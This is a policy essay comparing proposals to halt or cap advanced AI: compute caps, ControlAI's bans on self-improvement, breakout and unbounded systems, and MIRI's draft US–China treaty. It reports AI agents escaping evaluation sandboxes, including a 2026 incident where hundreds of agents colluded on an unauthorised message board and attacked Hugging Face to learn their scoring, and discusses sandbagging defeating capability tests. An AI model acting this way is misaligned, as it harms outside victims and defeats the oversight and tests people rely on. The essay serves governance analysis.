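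### Reasoning models and large groups of agents

Limiting only training compute makes sense if a model gets its abilities from training and needs little compute to run afterwards. But reasoning models such as o3 can do better when given more compute to answer. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and its weights are adjusted to favour the attempts that succeed. Aguirre counts the compute used for all the attempts as training compute, including the failed ones, because they affected the final weights. A regulator who counted only pre-training would miss this compute.

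The inference cap is meant to cover computation after training. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Aguirre said that reasoning models complicate compute governance only slightly, since running them at full power also takes large amounts of compute that governments can limit. He estimates that o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s to solve its test puzzles as fast as people do. Reasoning that uses as much compute as o3's could therefore run at about human speed under the cap, but no faster.

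The inference cap is very loose for ordinary text. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to keep pace with human thought, so a system at the cap could run about 33,000 copies at that speed. He says a comparable later model, Llama 405B, may need only a tenth as much, which would allow about 330,000 copies. Efficiency gains therefore weaken the inference cap as well as the training cap.

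The accounting rule treats copies that exchange messages as one system and adds their speeds together, because each copy's output depends on the others' computations. But a company could run ten separate groups, each just under the cap, as long as people substantially reworked any results that passed between them. The cap therefore doesn't limit a country's total use of AI. It is also harder to enforce than the training cap, because agents can cooperate over ordinary internet connections, whereas training a large model needs very fast links between chips.

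Aguirre is inconsistent about whether his 10^27 FLOP limit covers inference. His main provisions count all the compute that goes into an output, including inference, but his example of how to implement the caps counts only training. Consider a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then works on one project at 10^20 FLOP/s. If inference counts, the model reaches the limit after 58 days, because each step depends on the earlier ones and their compute adds up. If only training counts, it can continue indefinitely. Including inference seems clearly better, since it would restrain long-running agents and hardly affect chatbots. A chatbot running at 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 5,000 years to use the remaining 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

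### What a cap of 10^27 FLOP lets through

Aguirre wants his compute cap to prevent superintelligence, and he would deal with AGI mainly through liability and licensing. He thinks a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. No company has shown that it has built superintelligence, so the cap has not yet failed to prevent it.

A compute cap does much less to keep AI within the bounds of tools. Aguirre already counted o3 as strong in intelligence, and companies have since turned general models of this kind into agents. If Epoch AI's list of known training runs is complete, developers trained all of the 2026 agents with less than 10^27 FLOP. If it isn't, some may be above the cap, but outsiders can't tell which. I see no evidence that combining the three properties requires more compute than Aguirre would allow.

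The cap has also effectively loosened since he proposed it in March 2025. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10^27 FLOP in October 2026 can achieve about as much as 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP could have in March 2025.

Aguirre expects a limit to how far efficiency gains can reduce the compute that AI systems need. He told the Future of Life Institute that he did not think anyone could match GPT-4 with a thousandth of its compute. He thought a cap at or slightly above the level of early 2025 would probably allow systems somewhat more powerful than those of the time but not a runaway. As a very rough guide, he compared the compute used to train GPT-4 with what a human brain performs over 30 years. But GPT-4's training used only a fiftieth of the 10^27 FLOP that his cap allows. If 30 years of brain activity is enough to produce a human expert, human-level AI could require far less compute than the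 cap.

### Lowering the cap and buying time

To the objection that compute caps weaken as algorithms improve, Aguirre replies that the international agency in his plan could lower the limit to compensate. He also argues that even a cap that eventually fails would give people valuable time.

Governments would find it much harder to lower the cap than to adopt it. A cap above every existing model takes nothing away, but a lower one could outlaw products people already use and weights others have already copied. Aguirre himself warns that a capability is exceedingly difficult to roll back once it has spread. The country with the best algorithms would also have a reason to delay lowering the cap, because it would get more out of the existing one than its rival would. And a compute cap applies to tools and AGI alike, so one low enough to prevent AGI might also prohibit some of the general tools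 Aguirre wants to keep.

Inspection would also become harder. If inspectors at first had to find clusters of 100,000 H100s, then at sixfold progress a year they would have to find clusters of 2,800 after two years for the cap to hold capability constant. The number of chips would be smaller still, because chips improve. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by about 30% a year, and he admits that the hardware needed could become "uncomfortably small".

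His argument about time is stronger, and a simple calculation can estimate how long a cap might delay a given system. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Under a binding cap it grows only sixfold, so reaching a given level takes ln 30/ln 6, or about 1.9, times as long. A system that was two years away would then arrive after 3.8 years. With threefold progress in efficiency it would arrive after 4.9 years, and with 60-fold progress after 2.8. These estimates hold only if compute would otherwise have kept growing and the cap would not itself slow research. A delay of one to three years could be enough to set up inspections or improve methods of control, but it would be too short if governments had not already agreed on how to use it.

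If AI takes over AI research, the delay could be shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software and the improved version does research faster, all without new hardware. If this is possible, a limit on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Work by Gundlach and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it is, since the largest past gains depended on growing compute. But the cap of 10^27 FLOP is enough for fifty training runs the size of GPT-4's, and Aguirre sets no limit on how many models a laboratory may train. His accounting rule might restrain the loop more than the cap, because experiments that an AI ran and judged would count towards the resulting model. To enforce the rule, inspectors would need a reliable record of how each model was made.

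## A Narrow Path: banning dangerous properties

A compute cap applies equally to a protein-folding program and an agent that writes its own successor if both use the same amount of computation. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, would ban the properties that make some AI dangerous and keep compute limits as one safeguard among several. Its founder and director, Andrea Miotti, wrote the 2023 draft treaty. In October 2024 he and two colleagues, who post online as davekasten and Tolga, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years.

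### Three phases and twenty years

In Phase 0 (Safety) of *A Narrow Path*, countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to keep companies from building AI that nobody can control. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions so that these measures survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue groups. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

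Miotti explained the figure of 20 years in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called it "a forcing function" because a definite number let the authors ask whether all their measures together would hold for that long. Miotti thinks governments could build the institutions and the science in less time, but he allows for delay because they must not miss the deadline. Other AI development would continue, and he expects machines to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

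The moratorium could end once people knew what level of intelligence is too dangerous. Miotti compares today's researchers to people who studied heat before anyone had a thermometer. With a proper scale for intelligence, regulators could find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower humanity and set a limit well below it, as engineers do with the load on a bridge. But temperature is a single quantity, and intelligence may not be. AlphaFold is superhuman at one task and useless at all others, so it has no obvious place on such a scale.

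### No AIs improving AIs

Miotti considers this ban essential because an AI that can redesign itself or its successor can undo any other limit. It would also work too fast for people to follow.

To avoid banning ordinary software, "A Narrow Path" coins the term "found systems" for programs that emerge from mathematical optimisation, such as the training of a neural network. ControlAI proposes forbidding found systems from improving other found systems. People could still improve AI, and handwritten programs could still optimise other handwritten programs. Companies would have to adopt internal rules against machine self-improvement and teach them to their staff. Courts would decide borderline cases.

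Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. He would let AI transcribe a meeting of AI developers and let Nvidia use AI to design chips. The exemption for chips is generous, since better chips lead to better AI.

ControlAI's proposed ban would be hard to apply to some systems. Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, built by Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers kept it off the internet and reviewed every change. The agent looks like what ControlAI wants to ban, but it rewrote only the program around a language model, not the model's weights. A lawyer could argue that the improved part was ordinary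 code. ControlAI could reply that the agent found the new code by evolutionary search, which is a kind of optimisation.

An early critic of the plan argued that this ban would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful, and that it would prevent few dangers that the other conditions missed. The authors replied that their definition leaves most software untouched. Another reader pointed out that it still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, because developers use optimisation to find their weights. The definition therefore affects nearly all of an AI laboratory's work, even though it exempts most of the software industry.

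ControlAI's later documents leave the breadth of the ban unclear. In March 2025, the group advised the White House's science office on American AI policy. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) first proposes a ban on "autonomous self-improvement" but later says that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". Only the second wording would prohibit a laboratory's engineers from telling an AI to write training code that they then check.

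The choice between the two rules matters because many researchers see supervised work as the safe alternative. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and favor AI that does research jointly with people, from the first idea to the experiment. The broad rule would forbid this too. There is also unlikely to be an obvious moment when self-improvement begins. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler expected AI research to become automated task by task across many separate systems, without any single agent that improves itself.

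If Salib (2026) is right, the danger is smaller than Miotti thinks. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do. Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume and that regulators should concentrate on other risks. But his argument concerns what an AI would choose, and when a company orders the research, the AI's reluctance matters only if it can refuse.

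### No AIs that can break out of their environment

An AI breaks out when it leaves the virtual or physical environment where its operators put it. Miotti compares such an AI to a prisoner who can open the cell door, which makes the cell useless. He would put the burden of proof on developers. If a developer found that a model could break out, it would have to remove or contain that ability, and withdraw the model if it could do neither. Outside inspectors would decide whether a breakout had occurred, so that companies would not judge themselves.

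Miotti gives the example of o1, which OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer-security exercise that turned out to be faulty. The model gained control of part of the system hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved the problem there. It never left the server, so Miotti describes it as breaking through one of several barriers. A program that reads medical scans and cannot run code or reach a network would clearly be legal.

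The interviewer suggested that companies would want to prevent breakouts anyway. Miotti agreed that they should, but said that giving an AI wide access to a firm's systems can be profitable in the short term. He wants binding rules and also sees a strong case for liability.

A ban on AI that *could* break out is much harder to apply than a ban on AI that does. Investigators can establish from records whether a system escaped, but whether it could escape depends on the environment as well as the model, and a developer can't test a model in every environment its customers will build. ControlAI's 2025 wording would also let a regulator stop a system from using an outside network, even one it has permission to use, if the regulator thought the scope of that access unsafe by design. Many commercial agents are built to work on outside systems, so the effect of this rule would depend almost entirely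 on the regulator.

### No unbounded AIs

An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot say in advance what it will and will not be able to do. Engineers calculate how much weight a bridge can carry before building it, but AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, sometimes a year later. ControlAI proposes prohibiting a system unless its developer makes a robust safety case about its "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

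AlphaFold would pass because it produces only protein structures. A general chatbot would usually fail, though Miotti thinks developers could learn to bound general systems too. For instance, a developer might prove that a model could not discuss chemistry by showing that its training data contained none and that it had not worked the subject out from other material. Miotti would let developers choose the method.

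This condition depends more on what the developer knows than on how powerful the AI is, so a weak model could violate it and a very strong one could comply. Taken literally, it would have removed every leading chatbot from the market in 2024, because developers could predict roughly how much a larger model would improve overall but not when it would learn to persuade people or to program as well as a human.

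Testing does not fully solve the problem, because a model may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, writes that early research has demonstrated this behaviour. In June 2025 Apart Research ran an AI safety research competition to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*, and a reviewer praised one entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), for raising sandbagging. A safety case would therefore need evidence about how the model works internally as well as its test results.

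### A limit on general intelligence

ControlAI's last condition is that AI must not surpass human intelligence at general tasks. Since nobody can measure general intelligence directly, the group would rely on three kinds of licence:

- **Training.** A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It would have to submit plans for managing the risks, including a way to shut the model down.
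- **Computing.** A cloud provider or data centre would need a licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. It would have to track its hardware and identify its customers.
- **Applications.** Anyone building a product on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose. Products much like existing ones would get automatic approval.

The threshold for a computing licence is low. It is 10^17 FLOP/s, about the speed of 100 H100s, and a data centre just below it would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP. Miotti also wants to cap the total speed of each data centre, though at a high level, so that a country breaking the rules would need years, or smuggled chips, to train a forbidden model.

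Regulators would also give AI models the same tasks as remote workers, to catch small models with better algorithms. They would treat any model that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold. The rule would cover a system that did most office jobs better than the staff, but not AlphaFold. This test addresses the main weakness of a fixed compute cap, but it can be used only after a company has built the model, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could defeat it.

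### What members get and what happens to outsiders

Like Aguirre, Miotti tells governments that no country would win a race to superintelligence, but he doesn't expect that argument to restrain them if others race ahead. He addresses this problem in Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path*. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes two international bodies that would make restraint easier to check and more rewarding.

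The International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor the world's computing hardware. It would also check that each member licensed its developers and enforced the safety conditions, and members could check one another. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory with the security of a defence project. It would do more advanced research than private companies could, and members would share the results that proved safe.

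Countries outside the system would not get those benefits and could face sanctions if they developed forbidden AI. Miotti would also stop the spread of the most powerful models, including through the open release of their weights, because every new owner adds a risk and gives the others a reason to abandon restraint. He says the alternative to cooperation is war, possibly nuclear war, so governments should try cooperation first.

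GUARD could attract a country with no hope of building advanced AI alone. The interviewer asked what Nigeria would gain, and doubted that it would receive the benefits. Miotti conceded that many results would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A better AlphaFold, for example, might help someone design a new pathogen. GUARD would release such work only through special channels, perhaps to member governments alone. This is sensible, but members could be least sure of getting the most valuable results. The United States and China have less reason to join than Nigeria, because each can do the research itself and would have to share with its rival.

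The reviewer for Apart Research also noted that countries have little incentive to join a treaty under Phase 0, because they would restrict their companies first and get access to GUARD later. Fear of extinction might bring some governments in sooner, but only those that already believe in the danger.

ControlAI's advice to the US government made the offer less attractive to China. It proposed that the United States regulate first, then get Britain, France, China and others to accept American standards and pay their share of the costs. ControlAI was writing for the Trump administration and evidently chose terms that might appeal to it, but Chinese officials could reasonably see the deal as asking China to follow American rules.

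A critic who examined the plan from China's point of view complained that it barely addresses the politics of enforcement. National agencies would apply the safety conditions, and each would face pressure at home. A regulator that wanted to protect a favoured company could decide that its AI had not helped "considerably" with the next model, or that a thin safety case was robust. The country would then be following the wording of the treaty while its rivals thought it was cheating. Inspectors can settle a dispute about the number of chips in a building much more easily than one about the meaning of words like "considerably".

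Miotti answers doubts about treaties by citing the international controls on nuclear material, the Biological Weapons Convention and the rapid bans on human cloning. He admits that states have sometimes broken the convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

### Bans, thresholds and red lines

AI companies already watch for several of the properties that ControlAI would ban. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies. It found that the earliest policies set thresholds for abilities such as replicating autonomously or automating AI research. Companies generally promise to strengthen their safeguards if they reach such a threshold, whereas ControlAI's plan would require them to stop.

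A ban on a property also keeps its meaning as algorithms improve, whereas the agency in *Keep the Future Human* would have to keep revising a numerical limit. But outsiders can't see most of these properties, such as whether a person or an AI wrote a laboratory's training code. A treaty that restricts research therefore has to rely on people. Under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields and penalises forbidden work.

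Other campaigners have defined their red lines less precisely. More than 200 public figures and scientists backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, and it gives examples instead of a fixed list. Some are uses of AI, such as control of nuclear weapons or mass surveillance, and others are properties, such as the ability to replicate without permission. This breadth probably made the call easier to sign, but governments would still have to write the definitions that ControlAI has struggled with.

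A ban could also cover only the final result. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues for banning superintelligence outright. He was among more than 800 prominent people who called in 2025 for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public consents. Such a ban is simple to explain, but regulators would still need some earlier sign that a company was getting close. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions. AI could still assist with research as long as progress stayed slow enough to manage.

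### The conditions against the events of 2026

By 2026 the leading companies were openly using AI to build AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

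These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. AI's share of the code is also a poor measure of its share of the research, because much code is routine. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

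AI is not yet improving itself without people, so the companies may still be complying with the narrow rule against autonomous self-improvement. They have clearly broken the broad rule, because AI that writes four-fifths of a laboratory's code is giving considerable help with the next model, which Miotti said he wanted to prevent.

Because of the delay, companies would now lose much more by following the broad rule. When ControlAI published its plan in 2024, Anthropic could have complied without losing much, because Claude wrote little of the company's code. Anthropic would now have to stop using a tool that most of its programming depends on. A rival that secretly kept using AI would gain a larger advantage than in 2024, and inspectors would struggle to catch it.

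The most serious test of the ban on breakouts came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

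This was a breakout by any reasonable definition, and far more serious than o1's. The agents were also unbounded in ControlAI's sense, because they defeated the isolation OpenAI had relied on. Anthropic lost control of tests too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April.

These incidents support ControlAI's view that breakouts are a real danger and that companies' own interests are not enough to prevent them. It is less certain that a ban would have stopped them. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later version of ControlAI's proposals, would require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. But developers learn much of what a model can do by running it, and the Hugging Face breach began in such a test. A workable law would have to allow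 dangerous tests somewhere, probably in isolated facilities approved by inspectors. Such a law could have required better isolation before the July evaluation, whereas OpenAI paused some of its work only afterwards and voluntarily.

Rival governments might find a ban on breakouts easier to accept than a ban on AI research by AI, because no government wants its own systems to escape. Military use complicates this, because an agent that can break into a foreign network has many of the skills it would need to break out of its own. A state that wants such agents will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine them.

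## A draft US–China agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so members would assume that anyone who exceeded fixed limits on training without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This rule would avoid most of the judgements that ControlAI would leave to regulators about whether a system could break out or had given considerable help in developing its successor.

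The authors want general AI to stop advancing until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. In the two-country game, a country facing a risk that high does better to hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Much of the draft is meant to give that confidence to governments that don't trust each other. Abecassis compares the arrangement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

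### The limits on training

| Compute used | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited | More than 6 months |
| Above 10^24 FLOP of any training | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The times are for 16 H100s because that is the most computing power anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the draft. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years rather than five. Their estimate is shorter because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. The draft counts an 8-bit operation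 as one full operation, so a developer could not use lower precision to get around the limit.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is the same as in Miotti's 2023 treaty and well below the compute used to train GPT-4. Unlike Miotti's treaty, MIRI's draft prohibits only new training, so the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 could stay in use.

A model trained within the limit could still be quite capable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They set the limit below that to leave a margin for better algorithms. Even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, the lowest rate considered earlier, developers had used up that margin by October 2026.

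The draft sets a lower compute limit for post-training than for other training because many strong models are already public. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Governments can't recall weights that people have downloaded, but they can try to stop major improvements to them. The post-training limit is also the easiest to break in secret. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would reach it in six months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's assumptions, and their user could start from a model that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

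### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, and possibly its only ones. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips, testing new models and updating the thresholds. Either country could veto the body's decisions. Its Director-General could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

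Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes a less exclusive council. It has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and decides most questions by majority. Scher and colleagues chose a smaller council because no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers and because fewer members can change the rules faster.

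A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to give the Technical Body a compute estimate and access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body could examine the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. An American university that trained a model for three weeks on 20 H100s would need written approval from a Chinese inspector, unless the Technical Body had exempted that kind of work.

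Within 120 days, members would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The deadline looks optimistic, since the paper's timetable allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

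The Technical Body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. The Council could also limit annual production to prevent members from stockpiling chips and then leaving. Members could usually sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the US and China, because a country that left the agreement could use the equipment to make chips for many years.

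Most of these factories are in Taiwan. Aguirre does not explain how Taiwan and China could both join a treaty, but Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept chip inspections in the same way without signing anything alongside China.

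### Why the halt includes research

Limits on compute weaken as algorithms improve, and MIRI's draft is especially vulnerable to this because it permits small unmonitored clusters. If efficiency tripled every year, 16 H100s could do after five years what would take about 3,900 at the start. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

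A sudden advance would be worse, because governments might get no warning. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than deep learning.

The draft agreement would restrict research on more efficient or more capable general-purpose AI, and on ways to train it outside monitored facilities. Suppose 100 sites had 15 H100 chips each. If the chips worked together over the internet as efficiently as they do in one building, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three weeks. The draft would count the sites as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to find them.

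The restrictions also cover the design and manufacture of better AI chips, because better chips would make a secret data centre smaller and reduce its demand for electricity. Nvidia might have to stop improving its chips under MIRI's draft, whereas ControlAI would let it go on using AI to design them.

The Technical Body would decide which restricted research members must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research, so a company could not escape the rule by employing a researcher in one country to operate chips in another. Scher admits that checking compliance with the research ban is one of the plan's weak points.

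### What people could still do with AI

People could keep using existing models, including ChatGPT, and companies could run them on monitored chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The Technical Body could permit runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars.

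The draft would stop general AI roughly where it stood when the agreement took effect, so the agents already in use would remain and the world would not go back to tool AI. The paper considers shutting down or destroying the world's AI chips, which would give other countries far more time to react if one of them broke the agreement, but concludes that the benefits of keeping the chips are worth the risk. But a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours by running them at 40% of peak speed.

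The draft allows existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that running them could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that if AI became able to automate much of its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more intrusive. If Anthropic's recent figures for how much of its research Claude leads are even roughly right, a company could now use a permitted model on permitted chips to do banned research. The draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the Technical Body can't verify. Applied strictly today, that rule could shut down many of the services the draft was meant to preserve.

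### Adoption in stages

The authors do not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. They describe one possible route, which they call hypothetical:

1. The American and Chinese leaders renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure channels of communication. Each government tells the other about its most consequential systems once a year, in confidence, and gives notice of large training runs.
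3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, while other countries make their own commitments.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on controlling superintelligence, and governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen, because a government that had tracked its chips and tested inspections could stop AI development much faster in a crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the same MIRI team, makes this case and proposes that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and halt later. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that governments may prefer smaller steps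 but say the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

### Limits below existing models

Support will be hard to win for a limit that forbids companies to repeat what they did years ago. Scher and colleagues reply that arms-control treaties have often set limits below what countries already had. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of nuclear warheads each.

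These precedents show that governments will sometimes give up weapons they have paid for. But governments owned those weapons, whereas private companies own most advanced AI and expect to earn a great deal from it. Scher acknowledges this difference, comparing the market of about $10 billion for ozone-destroying chemicals before the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. The size of a market and the value of one company's shares are different measures, but AI is clearly the bigger business.

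MIRI's draft is less demanding than the naval treaty in one respect, because nobody has to scrap a model. American companies could therefore go on running their best models, while Chinese companies could no longer train anything to match them. The draft lists the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's costs, but a freeze would also protect part of that lead. China might reasonably ask for something in return, and the draft offers little specific to China beyond its equal seat on the Council.

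The paper argues that milder measures would not work. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years. I find this convincing as an argument for including China and other countries, but it doesn't show that the limit has to be 10^24 FLOP. The paper proposes a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, and it leaves the exact figure open to negotiation.

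### Science and free speech

A ban on publishing and teaching about a subject censors science, and in the United States it would face a First Amendment challenge. Scher replies that governments already restrict dangerous research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

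The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. A later dispute over government control of cryptographic code also ended without a Supreme Court ruling. An AI ban would be harder to defend in practice, since companies and universities around the world already have the relevant knowledge.

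Scher and colleagues hope the rules will do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that the rules must be fairly broad within it. The line between allowed and banned research would be hard to draw. A better training method might help a program read X-rays and also help a chatbot reason, and the Technical Body would have to decide whether to allow it. A researcher who misjudged what was allowed could face serious penalties. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might even treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

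They also accept that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and supervise computing. They answer that superintelligence would be worse for liberty, because if a company managed to control it, between one and ten people might be in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That is a fair reply if the agreement prevents superintelligence, but if it fails, people would have lost some of their freedom for nothing.

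### The two vetoes

When the powers disagree, the result depends on what they are deciding. If they can't agree to approve a training run, nobody trains the model. If they can't agree to relax a limit, the limit stays, which the proposal presents as protection against short-term pressure. Deadlock in either case may hurt business, but it keeps the halt in place.

Deadlock is dangerous when the Council must act to preserve the halt. Either power could let an emergency reduction in the thresholds lapse after 30 days, even if better algorithms had made it necessary. While the Council has only two members, each could also block a special inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

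The draft partly addresses the problem of a veto over inspections by letting each power investigate independently. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would add what its own intelligence services had found. A refusal to admit inspectors would itself arouse suspicion, and the draft allows a member to act in self-defence without the Council's prior approval. These provisions make the veto less useful to a country that cheats, but they also mean a blocked inspection could quickly lead to sabotage or a military strike. Yudkowsky and Soares's 15-member council could approve an inspection by majority vote, though I doubt Washington or Beijing would agree to let other countries outvote it on this.

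### Missing political will and the cost of delay

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after an alarming accident or a surge of public support, and that governments will then need a plan ready. This is a good reason to draft a treaty, but it doesn't make the two governments more likely to agree to one.

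Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July. They still believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but thought the political will was still lacking. They also warned that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

The plan becomes harder to enforce over time. Chips spread to more owners, and better algorithms make each chip more useful. As AI takes over more research, tracking a few thousand scientists becomes a less reliable way to find a forbidden project. Scher adds that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre before they arrive.

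His warning is a problem for the staged route, which would give both governments years of notice. A quick agreement would leave less time to hide chips, but governments would have to accept it before they had tested the inspections or come to trust each other. The best compromise may be to start tracking chips well before negotiating limits, as the paper suggests, because a government that hid chips later would then have to explain why they were missing from the records.

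## Checking whether a rival complies

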